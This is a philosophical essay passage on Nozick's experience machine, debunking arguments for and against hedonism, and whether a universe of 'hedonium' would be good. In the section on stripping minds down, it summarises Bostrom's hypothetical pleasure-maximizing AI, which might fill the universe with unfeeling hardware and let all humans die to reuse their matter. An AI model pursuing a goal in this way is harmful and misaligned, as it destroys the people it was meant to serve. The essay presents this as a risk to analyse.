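A better test would use lives that nobody admires. Imagine a man who enjoys a career of cheating pensioners out of their savings. In one version his victims are real, and in the other he is in a machine and has no victims. The two lives feel the same to him. If people think that the real swindler's life was better for him, admiration can't be the reason. If they prefer the simulated life, they may be letting the victims' suffering affect their judgment of how good his life is for him, which would support de Lazari-Radek and Singer's general suspicion. That result would not be conclusive, since some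 people believe that doing wrong makes a person's own life go worse.

Silverstein proposes two other kinds of value that we might confuse with well-being. A life in a tank may strike us as ugly, or as unworthy of a human being because it doesn't develop human abilities. Silverstein thinks these reactions are so closely tied to our ideas of well-being that no change to the thought experiment could separate them. If so, it will be hard to show that they cause the intuition. The philosopher James Griffin insists that he prefers reality because it would make "a better life for me to live". Silverstein is right that Griffin could be mistaken about this, but that doesn't show that he is.

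This explanation also creates a problem for hedonistic utilitarians. If a life in the machine is just as good for the person but lacks beauty or excellence, and that lack is a real loss, then pleasure may be all that is good for people, but it isn't the only thing worth having in the world. Silverstein can accept this because he is defending only a view about well-being, but a hedonistic utilitarian needs a further argument that beauty and excellence have no value of their own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's proposal avoids the problem if we admire the scientist for the happiness that the discoveries bring to other people.

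### Does the argument also undercut hedonism?

Evolution can also explain why pleasure seems good. Food, warmth and sex helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and pleasure drew them toward these. Ancestors who thought their own pleasure was worthless would have ignored a useful signal and probably left fewer descendants. The belief that pleasure is good could therefore have spread whether or not it was true. If such an origin discredits the belief that accomplishment is good for us, it seems to discredit the belief about pleasure too.

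The philosopher Sharon Street has used evolution to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are good independently of our attitudes. Lin notes Street's claim that a similar argument could start from any causal influence on what we value. Silverstein's theory of desire describes one such influence. A hedonist who uses that theory to argue against the value of reality has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't also count against the value of pleasure.

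Bramble asks which intuitions about well-being are left uncontaminated, since we need to rely on some of them to have any theory of it. Silverstein seems to think that the desire for happiness responds to something really valuable, but Bramble finds the argument for this underdeveloped.

This symmetry reply does not put hedonism's opponents ahead. Most of them agree that pleasure is good and only add that reality is good as well, so the belief that pleasure is good doesn't favor either side. If hedonists give up that belief, they lose the support it gives them against someone who says that nothing is good for anyone. To have a reason to believe their own theory, they must show that we know the value of pleasure in some way that debunking arguments can't discredit.

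### Knowing pleasure's goodness by feeling it

Hewitt, who now publishes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, claims that we do. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, she argues that goodness is a quality of experience, as redness is. You can't be wrong that a painting looks red to you, even if it isn't red. Similarly, you can't be wrong about the pleasure you feel when you look at it, even if the painting has no value in itself, and goodness is one of the qualities of that pleasure. She calls this quality "ought-to-be-ness". Pain has the opposite quality, which is why we can see that a life of nothing but suffering would be worse than no experience at all.

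If she is right, a debunking argument could discredit our belief in the value of reality without affecting our belief in the value of pleasure. Evolution may have determined which things we enjoy, but when we enjoy them, we are directly aware that the enjoyment is good. We can't be aware of the value of genuine friendship in this way, because a perfect deception would feel the same.

The essay *Against meta-ethical hedonism* argues that this kind of awareness can't show us that pleasure is good, whichever account of value one accepts. If the goodness of pleasure is something over and above the feeling, then being aware of the feeling doesn't make us aware of its goodness. If goodness is identical to some natural property, perhaps the feeling itself, being aware of the feeling still wouldn't tell us that it is identical to goodness, just as people drank water for thousands of years without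 learning that it was H₂O. The essay accepts that our convictions about pleasure, and even more about pain, are unusually strong, but denies that they have a uniquely secure source.

Hewitt Rawlette can reply that the comparison with water begs the question, because she thinks we get the concept of goodness from feeling pleasure. In her view, a person who had never felt pleasure or pain might have desires but would not have our idea of something worth wanting. This is a serious answer, though it makes a strong claim about where the concept comes from. People also call honesty and knowledge good in themselves, and they don't seem to be misusing the word.

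A different problem is that pleasures vary so much. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, bracing pleasure of a beer on a hot day, and says they don't feel at all alike. If no single feeling is common to all pleasures, we can't discover that pleasure is good by noticing such a feeling. Hewitt Rawlette argues for a common quality mainly from evidence about pain. Physical pain and intense sadness both make people cry and involve some of the same brain areas, and opioids relieve both physical pain and the distress of animals separated from their group. But two experiences can share some of their biology without sharing a feeling.

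Bramble, who also thinks that pleasures share a felt quality, answers Feldman by arguing that we are bad at observing our own experience. He cites Eric Schwitzgebel, who tells of sincerely looking for signs of anger while washing the dishes and finding none, although his wife could see the anger in his face. Daniel Haybron adds that a tense person may not notice the tension until they get a massage. We may likewise fail to notice something that all pleasures have in common. This is a reasonable reply to Feldman, but it is hard to combine with the claim that we can't be mistaken about the goodness we feel. If we are too bad at introspection to tell whether pleasures have anything in common, it seems unlikely that we are infallible about their value.

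Even if direct awareness works perfectly, it shows only that pleasure is good, while hedonism is the claim that nothing else is. Hewitt Rawlette tries to close this gap by arguing that we have no comparable way of knowing that anything else has value. But genuine love could have value even if we can't detect it.

A listener asks Hewitt Rawlette about a married couple. Someone has secretly kidnapped one spouse and replaced them with a perfect robot, while the kidnapped spouse lives elsewhere with a robot copy of the other. Both people are as happy as before. Hewitt Rawlette doesn't find this obviously terrible and suspects that her preference for the real spouse is only a preference. But she is also strongly drawn to the idea that caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings, and says that if she has any doubt about hedonism, this is it. She allows that this value may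 be real, even though she can't see how we could know about it.

### The intuitions on hedonism's side

Hedonists also rely on the intuition that nothing can be good for you if you never feel anything. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, discusses Uriah Kriegel's version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Charles Siewert. God offers to satisfy all your desires and let you produce great works, but you will lose all phenomenal consciousness. You will think and act as before, but you will no longer feel anything. Kriegel says that accepting would take away all the value his life has for him, and that he would be no worse off if God destroyed him and replaced him with a duplicate.

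The offer reverses Nozick's, since it provides achievements without experiences. Kriegel would turn down both. Levy finds this puzzling. If writing a great book is worth nothing to you without experience, and the experience is worth little without the book, why should the two together be worth so much? Levy is right that this needs explaining, though it isn't contradictory, since a lock is useless without its key. The philosopher Gwen Bradford suggests that consciousness brings an achievement into a person's experience and so unites it with the person. Levy replies that having the information available to one's thinking might unite them just as well, without any feeling.

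Levy takes no position on the experience machine, but suggests that Kriegel's intuition may belong to a particular time and culture. In Homer's *Iliad*, the greatest good is *kleos*, the glory of great deeds. A Greek of that period might have accepted God's offer for his own sake. Levy admits to not being a classicist, and the evidence is mixed, since in the *Odyssey* the dead Achilles says he would rather work for a poor farmer than rule over all the dead. But if cultural variation casts doubt on intuitions about well-being, that includes one that hedonists need. A Homeric hero would presumably have refused Nozick's machine too, because imaginary victories win no fame.

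The Greek example also bears on Bramble's main argument for the experience requirement. Bramble argues that if fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could benefit them after death. But Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became very famous after they died, and we still think of their lives as unfortunate. Bramble concludes that nothing can benefit the dead, so nothing can benefit the living without affecting their experiences. Someone who valued glory as the Homeric Greeks did would say that it can benefit the dead. Even people who think van Gogh's life was unfortunate could say that fame after death did him some good, but too little to make up for years of loneliness and illness. Bramble accepts that this is possible, but sees no principled reason why such benefits should always be small.

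Hedonism remains a minority view among philosophers. In 2016, Bramble could name only four notable recent defenders. One of them, Ben Bradley, wrote the chapter on hedonism in the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026). Lin holds that the experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively refute it. Lin also notes that, among the philosophers who try to explain away anti-hedonistic intuitions, only Silverstein claims that such explanations can leave those intuitions with no force as evidence.

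The hedonist's best hope is to combine several partial explanations. But Silverstein, Hewitt and Crisp all rely on the idea that valuing more than pleasure is useful, so their explanations mostly succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 25% chance that this usefulness alone would be enough to produce the intuition, and an independent 25% chance that misplaced admiration alone would. The chance that at least one is enough is then about 44%, and the ratio in favor of reality falls from 4 to about 1.6. Someone who began undecided between hedonism and the value of reality would end up about 62% confident that reality matters, instead of 80%.

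## What would a hedonium future contain?

If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a future in which billions of people lie in experience machines would waste most of the available resources. A customer of Nozick's machine remembers the past, sees a world and makes plans, and all this takes up brain tissue that could be producing pleasure instead. Hedonium would leave out these functions and use its resources only to produce pleasure.

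### Where the word comes from

"Hedonium" is probably modeled on "computronium", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined as matter turned into the most efficient computer that physics allows. By June 2010, the wiki of LessWrong (2010), an online forum about rationality and AI, had a page on "utilitronium", a word already used in the forum's comments. A "utilitronium shockwave" would convert all the matter in the universe into utilitronium, spreading at close to the speed of light.

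The EA Forum credits the word "hedonium" to *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* by the researcher Carl Shulman (2012). Shulman considered computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using little energy. Hedonium would be hardware designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" would be its counterpart for pain. Shulman assumed by default that the two would be equally efficient. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described how an AI might make hedonium.

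People often use "hedonium" and "utilitronium" interchangeably, but utilitronium can be broader. For a utilitarian who cares about satisfied preferences, it would be matter arranged to satisfy as many preferences as possible. In 2011, a LessWrong contributor pointed out that utilitronium need not be conscious if its creator's goals don't require consciousness. "Orgasmium" is closer in meaning to hedonium, and LessWrong's *Hedonium* treats the two as the same, a uniform substance with limited consciousness in "a constant state of supreme bliss".

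That definition adds intensity, which Shulman's does not require. As the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) points out, hardware that produces the greatest total pleasure might produce an enormous number of mild pleasures rather than the most intense ones, if mild pleasures took few enough resources to produce.

### Why a maximizer would strip minds down

The case for hedonium follows from hedonistic utilitarianism and a fact about resources:

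1. Only the total of pleasure minus pain matters, regardless of who or what feels it.
2. Matter, energy and time are limited.
3. So using resources for one purpose means giving up the pleasure they could have produced elsewhere.
4. So any use of resources that produces less pleasure than the best alternative makes the future worse, even if it produces some.
5. So the best future puts everything into the most efficient way of producing pleasure, apart from what it takes to build and maintain the system.

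The fourth step rules out any mental faculty that doesn't add more pleasure than the same resources would produce elsewhere. Suppose a simple digital mind needs 10 units of computing power and feels 10 units of pleasure. Adding a memory lets it savor its past, which raises its pleasure to 15 but doubles its computing needs to 20. With 200 units of computing power, we could run 20 simple minds and get 200 units of pleasure, or 10 minds with memories and get 150. A maximizer would therefore delete the memories, even though each mind with a memory is happier.

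Bostrom applies this reasoning to an imagined AI whose final goal is pleasure. The AI builds computronium and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, language and executive function, which includes planning and self-control. It might also simulate the reward circuitry coarsely, without the finer workings of individual neurons. It could store the results of repeated computations in a table and look them up, and many minds could share most of their computational machinery.

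These shortcuts raise different worries. Leaving out memory and language changes what kind of being has the feeling, but the feeling may still be pleasure. Replacing computations with stored answers may remove the feeling altogether. If a thousand minds share nearly all their machinery, it is unclear whether they feel a thousand pleasures or one. Bostrom's AI would settle such questions by its own definition of pleasure. If that definition were slightly wrong, the AI could fill the universe with hardware that feels nothing and count it as a complete success.

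Humans would not survive this process either. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom's remark that simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". Even very happy people would die, because the matter in their bodies could produce more pleasure in another form.

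A hedonium future would also need machines to maintain and protect the hedonium, and these might be highly intelligent without feeling anything. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) argues that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, which a uniformly blissful mind can't do. Hedonium could not gather energy, repair itself or notice an approaching asteroid.

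The derivation also assumes that pleasure comes in units that can be added up. Knutsson doubts that anyone has explained what these units are, and compares the problem to asking whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce, which we couldn't answer without knowing how much fear equals a given amount of pride. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a subject can notice. But a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might seem to score highly without enjoying itself any more than a happy human does. The lack of a clear unit is a serious problem for anyone trying to design hedonium. It is less damaging to the general argument for stripping minds down, because we can often tell that one experience is more pleasant than another without a unit, and some ways of using resources would presumably produce far more pleasure than others.

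### Could something so simple be happy?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questioned whether hedonium could be as simple as people imagine in *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015). He began with a crude design, a program that keeps a counter called "My_happiness" at its maximum and endlessly repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would announce ultimate suffering, although nothing inside it had changed. The counter's label therefore can't make the program happy.

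Armstrong thinks symbols get their meaning from how they correspond to the world. He imagines a brain that forms by chance and happens to have the same thoughts as Napoleon during a battle. There is no battle around it, and its predictions are worthless. We interpret its thoughts as being about a battle only because we have heard of Napoleon. A simulated Napoleon in a detailed virtual world is different, because his thoughts help him predict what will happen there.

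The same requirement means that happy thoughts take a lot of resources to produce. Suppose the happiest possible experience involves remembering an earlier joy. Armstrong argues that a program has to store memories, retrieve them and use them before any part of it counts as a memory. A line of code that points to a memory stored somewhere else isn't enough, since someone could change what is stored there without changing the line. Looking forward to something is also demanding, because a mind with real expectations can be surprised and revise them. If the same few seconds run over and over, an expectation is either right every time or wrong every time, which Armstrong thinks makes it meaningless.

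A program that meets all these requirements may be a rich agent living in a varied environment. Armstrong says he would probably not object to a universe full of such agents, made as happy as possible, but he doubts "hedonium" is the best name for it.

The argument works well against the crude program and against complicated emotions such as nostalgia, but it is less convincing about simple pleasures. A baby enjoys warm milk without having a concept of happiness, and its pleasure doesn't seem to depend on predicting anything. Bostrom's stripped-down minds are supposed to copy the circuitry behind pleasures like this, not to say that they are happy. One reader of Armstrong's essay similarly suggested that an animal could be just as happy as a human, and that any minimum complexity would only limit how densely we could pack pleasure into the universe. Armstrong replied that the minimum should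 be higher than the human level, because a mind also needs a sufficiently complex environment. This strong claim seems to imply either that simple animals feel no pleasure or that their surroundings make up for what their minds lack.

Nobody knows how much of a mind pleasure requires. If it needs only a small circuit, hedonium could be as bare as Bostrom describes. If it needs memory, learning and a world to explore, the most efficient arrangement would include them. The derivation implies that a utilitarian should choose the real pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce, but it doesn't establish what that pleasure would be like.

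### Many mild pleasures or fewer intense ones

In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) asks how intense the pleasure would be. He considers robots that spread through space, copying themselves and turning planets into pleasure-producing matter. If each additional unit of pleasure on a planet is harder to produce than the last, he argues, the robots would produce more pleasure in total by moving on before perfecting each planet, leaving a trail of mediocre experiences. The name "potatium" presumably refers to the philosopher Derek Parfit's image of lives that contain nothing better than Muzak and potatoes.

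Suppose, for example, that reaching a new planet takes 3 units of effort. Producing the first 10 units of pleasure there takes 1 unit of effort, the next 10 take 2, the next 10 take 6, and the last 10 take 12. The robots have 120 units of effort to use.

| Pleasure per planet | Cost per planet, including travel | Planets converted | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 300 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 400 |
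| 30 | 12 | 10 | 300 |
| 40 (perfected) | 24 | 5 | 200 |

The robots produce the most pleasure by stopping halfway on each of 20 planets, which yields twice as much as perfecting five. If travel took fewer resources, they would do best to stop even earlier. If it took none, they would do best to produce only 10 units on each planet, as long as they didn't run out of planets.

The robots might run out of planets, though. If only five were within reach, the best use of their effort would be to perfect all five. Trammell accepts that planets would generally end up closer to perfection if time is finite, because spreading out becomes less rewarding. Pearce notes that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, which under current physics seems to put distant regions permanently out of reach, though he adds that cosmologists may revise this picture. A civilization might therefore spread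 quickly at first and improve its planets later.

The argument also depends on resource requirements rising as Trammell supposes. They might rise because the robots would use the most accessible energy and materials first. But if a planet has plenty of both, each additional digital mind should need about as much as the first. Rising requirements would then affect how intense each mind's pleasure should be, rather than how soon the robots should leave. Even so, the most efficient minds might feel only mild contentment. This is McTaggart's oyster again, with its small pleasures spread across space instead of time, and it is far from the supreme bliss that "orgasmium" suggests.

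### Less extreme kinds of bliss

Most people who hope for a very happy future want something less drastic than hedonium. Pearce proposes keeping people as they are in most respects and making them much happier. His manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eliminate suffering from the living world over the next thousand years or so. People would still have better and worse moments, which he calls "gradients of bliss", but even their worst moments would be better than our best. A person whose plan was failing would feel a little less wonderful, and that drop would alert them to the problem, as pain does now.

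Pearce thinks this idea appeals to more people than utilitronium because it preserves most of their memories, values and preferences. If someone turned your body into utilitronium, the resulting bliss would not seem to be yours. But he questions whether this should put us off, observing that people lose their sense of self during an orgasm and rarely complain that it lasts too long. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since someone can want an orgasm to last longer without wanting it to replace everything else in their life.

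Hindriks and Douven's experience pill, which just over half of their participants accepted, is the closest thing to Pearce's proposal in the experiments on Nozick's machine. More people might accept Pearce's version, because they would still feel somewhat worse when things went badly.

Another possibility is a rich life in a simulated world. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's later work imagines a benevolent superintelligence that has uploaded everyone into a virtual universe, where people can change their surroundings as easily as they would change a computer's wallpaper. They could still have friends, argue and write novels. If their friends are uploaded people too, the relationships are as real as any conducted online. This would be an inefficient way to produce pleasure, because the computers would have to simulate the surroundings, and each person would need enough of a mind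 to understand the others.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what would make life worth living if advanced AI went well and solved all our practical problems. Nothing would require human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Exercise would be pointless if tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and so would studying if an AI could write knowledge directly into their brains. Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence" against the futility of such a life. One is pleasure, but he doesn't think people need to settle for pleasure alone. The Independent reports some of his other examples. Enhanced minds could find new beauty in nature or quantum physics. People could pursue goals that nobody needs them to reach, as climbers already do on Everest. They could also make a gift by hand for someone they love, which no machine could do for them because what matters is who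 made it.

Minds in constant bliss are much closer to hedonium. Their best-known precursors are the rats in the psychologist James Olds's experiments in the 1950s, which could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. According to *Wirehead Hedonism*, some rats pressed it up to 10,000 times an hour when the electrode was in one of the most rewarding areas. The rats may not have been in bliss, since Berridge found that animals can want something intensely without liking it. If a future device did produce real, permanent bliss in a human brain, the person might keep their memories and their ability to speak but would have little reason to use either.

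The table below compares these futures with Bostrom's stripped-down version of hedonium.

| Future | Persons | Memory | Relationships | Agency | Contact with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised baseline of mood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rich simulated lives | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other people are there too | Yes, within the simulation | Partial |
| Deep Utopia | Yes | Yes, though people could edit it | Yes | Yes, but nothing depends on it | Yes, unless people choose virtual lives |
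| Minds in constant bliss | Perhaps | Perhaps, but hardly used | Unlikely | Very little | Very little |
| Hedonium | No | No | No | No | No |

A hedonistic utilitarian ranks these futures only by how much pleasure they contain, so the other columns matter only if they affect the total. For everyone else, the table shows how much more hedonium leaves out than Nozick's machine does, which is one reason objections to the machine may not apply directly to hedonium. If Armstrong is right about what happiness requires, hedonium would have to contain agents with memories who explore their surroundings, and the last row would look more like the second.

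People could also move down the table gradually. Bostrom expects human nature to become entirely malleable once technology is advanced enough. Someone living in his utopia might first remove their tendency to get bored, then their grief for people they have lost, and later their need for company. They could choose each change freely and be happier for it, but after enough changes, little might remain of the person who made the first choice.

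## Does the objection carry over from one life to a universe?

The experience machine and hedonium both put pleasure in place of nearly everything else people care about. But Nozick asked people to choose about their own lives, while a civilization able to fill a galaxy with hedonium would be choosing which minds should exist. Some of his reasons for refusing the machine apply only to someone who already has a life to leave behind, so refusing it does not necessarily mean refusing hedonium.

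### The two arguments side by side

Bramble's version of Nozick's argument has a close counterpart for hedonium:

| | Experience machine | Hedonium |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Plugging in would not be best for a person | A universe of hedonium would not be the best future |
| Implication | Hedonism implies that it would be | Hedonistic utilitarianism implies that it would be |
| Conclusion | Hedonism is false | Hedonistic utilitarianism is false |

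The argument about hedonium is valid, but the intuition it relies on needs separate support. If the experience machine thought experiment refutes hedonism, utilitarians lose the claim that only pleasure makes a life good, which is their usual reason for wanting hedonium, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to oppose it.

Suppose a certain amount of energy can support a human life with 100 units of pleasure, and that friendship, achievement and contact with reality are worth another 400 units to the person living it. This person would be right to refuse a machine that tripled their pleasure and took away the rest, since 300 is less than 500. But suppose the same energy could run hedonium that feels 10,000 units of pleasure. Someone who rejects hedonism but simply adds up all the goods, including friendship and contact with reality, should still favor a universe of hedonium.

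To avoid this result, they could value the other goods in the human life at more than 99 times its pleasure. They could also refuse to add in this way, holding that no amount of bare pleasure makes up for the loss of everything else, or that extra pleasure matters less once a world contains plenty. These views are reasonable, but someone can refuse Nozick's machine without holding any of them.

### What a new mind has to lose

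Hedonium of the kind Bostrom describes has no memories, beliefs or plans, so several reasons for refusing the experience machine do not apply to it. Some of them can still be raised as objections to a world made of hedonium.

| Reason to refuse the machine | For a new hedonium mind | For a world of hedonium |
|---|---|---|
| You would abandon a familiar life | It has no earlier life | A loss only if hedonium replaces existing people |
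| You would leave people you love | It has never loved anyone | Nobody loves anybody |
| Your beliefs would be false | It has no beliefs | Nobody knows anything |
| You would only seem to achieve things | It doesn't even seem to | No achievements, real or apparent |
| You would stop being brave or kind | It never was | Nobody has a character |

Kagan's deceived businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are only pretending. We pity him because of the gap between what he thinks he has and what he has. A hedonium mind has no such gap. It also doesn't obviously lack anything it ought to have. A mole can't see the stars, but we don't think its life is going badly for that reason.

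Bramble thinks the experience machine objection is weaker when we compare two lives that feel the same from birth to death, because it is much easier to believe that two such lives are equally good than that someone halfway through life would do best to plug in. If so, part of our resistance to the machine comes from what a person would leave behind by plugging in. That part doesn't apply to a newly created mind, which has nothing to leave behind.

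Other reasons for refusing the machine apply more strongly to hedonium. A customer of Nozick's machine at least has the experience of writing a poem or of loving someone and being loved. Hedonium has no such experiences, not even of imaginary company. People who value these experiences even when they are illusions must count their absence as a further loss. But no hedonium mind misses them, so their absence has to count against hedonium in some other way.

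### Three complaints about hedonium

People who object to hedonium may mean that it is bad for the minds in it, that those minds have good lives but make up a poor world, or that creating it wrongs the beings it replaces. Someone can accept any one of these complaints and reject the other two.

The experience machine gives little reason to think that hedonium is bad for its own minds. Nozick argued that life in the machine would not be the best life, but it could still be quite a good one. Someone who plugs in also gives up a fuller life they could have had. A hedonium mind never had that option, because using the energy to run a mind with friends and memories would have created a different mind. An objective list theorist can still say that hedonium scores highly on pleasure and zero on everything else, so its life is worse than ours in most respects. The same is true of a contented mouse,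 and few people think it is bad for the mouse to exist.

Nozick didn't ask about the value of whole worlds, so the refusals bear only indirectly on the idea of a poor world. They are most relevant to it if the debunkers are right. Bramble mentions the possibility that people are judging a life in the machine to be meaningless or ugly, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer suspect that people favor the real life because it contributes something to the world. These reactions may be relevant to what kind of universe to make, even though they are irrelevant to what is good for one person.

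The complaint that hedonium wrongs those it replaces has the least to do with the experience machine, which people enter voluntarily. Killing people to make room for hedonium seems wrong, but so does killing them to make room for other happy people. Nozick's "utility monster", from the same 1974 book, is closer to this complaint. It gets so much more pleasure from every resource than anyone else does that utilitarians apparently ought to sacrifice everyone to it. Hedonium is similar because it is designed to produce the most pleasure from each unit of energy. The machine adds some evidence about consent, since people who refuse bliss with a simulated world would presumably refuse it without one. But as far as anyone knows, most galaxies contain nobody to wrong, so an objection only to replacing people gives no reason to oppose hedonium there.

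### A world of pure pleasure machines

Kelly Inglis's survey comes closest to asking about hedonium. Some other surveys, including Weijers's, find a majority in favor of a modified experience machine. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) argues that this doesn't suggest most people are open to hedonism, because Nozick's machine and its variants offer more than pleasure. They provide a rich life in which someone might pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, and a person could choose the machine for those pursuits without being a hedonist.

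Inglis therefore removed the simulated world. In this version, every sentient being is plugged into a pure pleasure machine, which produces only a constant high like that of heroin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university, "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?" Only 5.3% said yes. The encyclopedia describes the study as the first of its kind at a Chinese university, whereas most earlier participants came from English-speaking countries.

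Inglis included everyone to reduce moral bias, presumably because no friends or dependents remain outside for a customer to neglect. According to the encyclopedia, however, this could increase that bias. People tend to treat moral judgments as universal and judgments about their own good as personal. They think murder is wrong for everybody, but someone who decides that video games are bad for them needn't think the same about their neighbor. Asking what should happen to every sentient being may therefore prompt a moral answer.

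The encyclopedia also suggests that some participants may have found the machine boring or its bliss disgusting. Boredom would be a misreading, since nobody in constant bliss is bored. Disgust is harder to dismiss. If the description reminded participants of heroin, it probably also reminded them of addiction and early death, which the machine doesn't cause, and in China perhaps of the Opium Wars. But a person might also be disgusted to see a being capable of much more reduced to a single feeling, which is the objection Inglis wanted to test.

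The wording of the question creates a bigger difficulty. It combines whether the future is good with whether we should aim for it, so someone who thinks it would be good but wrong to bring about has to answer no. It also leaves out whether life in the machines is good for the beings inside them. A hedonist about well-being could answer no without contradiction, for example because they think a world needs beauty as well as well-being. According to the encyclopedia, Inglis took the result to disprove hedonism about well-being. But in the abstract, Inglis concludes that hedonism is "a deficient theory of value", and the evidence fits that broader claim better.

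The result therefore counts mainly against hedonistic utilitarianism. Very few participants approved of a world containing only pleasure, even though approving meant calling it a good future, not the best possible one. The result can't show why so few approved. Because Inglis's machines hold beings who already exist, some participants may have objected on behalf of people who would lose their families and plans. A follow-up could fill the machines with newly created minds and ask separately whether their lives are good for them, whether the world is good, and whether it would be wrong to create it.

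### Starting from a universe of hedonium

Participants in Inglis's study also judged pure pleasure from within a varied world, so they may have been defending what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks for this by asking people who oppose a change whether they would also oppose the opposite change. The version for whole futures below is original to this report, so there are no survey results for it.

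Suppose hedonium has filled the reachable universe for a billion years, maintained by unfeeling machines. The machines could dismantle it and use the matter to create a varied civilization whose people fall in love, argue, make discoveries and sometimes suffer, but total pleasure would fall enormously. Should the machines do it? Readers can compare their answer with the one they give to the ordinary question of whether a varied civilization should turn itself into hedonium.

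| Turn a varied civilization into hedonium? | Dismantle hedonium to make a varied civilization? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Variety is better wherever we start, so the objection to hedonium survives |
| No | No | We are attached to whatever exists, or oppose destroying existing minds |
| Yes | No | Hedonium is better wherever we start |
| Yes | Yes | We may value change itself, or have misunderstood one of the questions |

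Refusing both changes would be the hardest answer to interpret. Someone might do so out of status quo bias, or because they think it is wrong to end a mind that is enjoying itself. To separate these motives, suppose that hedonium wears out by itself, one grain at a time, and the machines only have to decide what to make from the worn-out matter. Hedonium is still the status quo, but changing it no longer requires killing anything. A person who would keep replacing old hedonium with new, yet wouldn't build any in our universe, is probably attached to the status quo.

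In the last case, the universe is empty, so there is nothing to preserve, and the machines can fill it with hedonium or with a varied civilization. Someone who refused both earlier changes but chooses the civilization here thinks it makes a better world, whatever their reasons for leaving existing hedonium alone. If they have no preference, their resistance to hedonium was mostly a wish to keep what we have. A hedonistic utilitarian would choose hedonium in every case.

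These questions can't remove every bias, because everyone who answers them is familiar with ordinary friendship and pain but not with permanent bliss. People are also likely to picture the varied civilization at its best. A fair description would include how much its inhabitants suffer, since even a little suffering per person adds up to a great deal across a galaxy.

### Minds that want only bliss

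A desire theorist can object to the experience machine without claiming that reality or variety is good in itself, because most of us want more than pleasure and the machine would frustrate those other desires. This objection relies on desires we already have, so it need not apply to hedonium, whose designers can decide what its minds want. They could build minds whose only desire is to feel exactly what they are feeling. Every desire in the universe would then be satisfied, and a utilitarian who adds up satisfied desires should welcome this outcome.

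The problem also arises within a single life. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in, since the machine would then give them what they wanted. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines a device that uses minor brain surgery, rather than a simulation, to make you want everything that actually happens. You then go back to your ordinary life. Nothing frustrates you, but you also have no reason to change anything, so you sink into lethargy. This seems bad for you, although all your desires are satisfied.

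Forrester considers how a desire theorist could object to the surgery. They could judge a change of desires by the desires you had before it. But then almost any change looks like a mistake, because it makes you less likely to get what you used to want, and a child who wants to be an astronaut should never give up that desire. Judging the change by your later desires allows people to grow up, but it favors desires that are easy to satisfy. By that standard, taking up woodworking is better than longing to go to Mars, and wanting what you already have is better than either, which leads to the desire machine.

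Another proposal is that new desires should develop coherently out of old ones. The surgery fails this test because it changes too much at once. Forrester replies that coherence is too easy to achieve, since a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The proposal helps even less against hedonium, because a new mind has no old desires for its new ones to fit, so its designers cannot violate the requirement.

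Forrester's own solution is that satisfying a desire benefits you more when the desire is fitting, meaning that its object is worth wanting. The desire machine makes people want every injustice that occurs, so on this view they gain little from getting it. Forrester accepts that this gives up the idea that our own desires settle what is good for us. Even so, the solution may not rule out hedonium. Bliss seems worth wanting if anything is, and a mind that wants only bliss has no desire for injustice. Forrester also allows that what is fitting can vary between beings. Dog food, for example, is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. Perhaps bliss is all a hedonium mind could fittingly want. A desire theorist who says it should want friendship too would need something close to an objective list.

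Desire theorists have one real way to avoid favoring hedonium. Some philosophers think we have reason to satisfy existing desires but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them, much as you should keep your promises but needn't make a promise merely because you could keep it. On this view, a universe of satisfied hedonium minds is no better than an empty one. But the satisfaction of desires would also give us no reason to create any other happy future, such as one full of poets and scientists.

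### Discovery pills and the future

Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) addresses the future more directly than Nozick did. It begins with a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. When Stock replied that they would be much more fun than doing science, Yudkowsky accepted this but still refused them.

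He then argues against reducing everything we value to happiness. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he will feel less pain, but that needn't be his only reason for taking it, or even the main one. Similarly, showing that happiness results from most of our choices, or that it is their most important result, doesn't show that it is the only result we value.

Yudkowsky doesn't think beauty or truth has value without anyone to experience it. He would not value a screensaver producing beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw. He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. The pill and hedonium supply only the joy.

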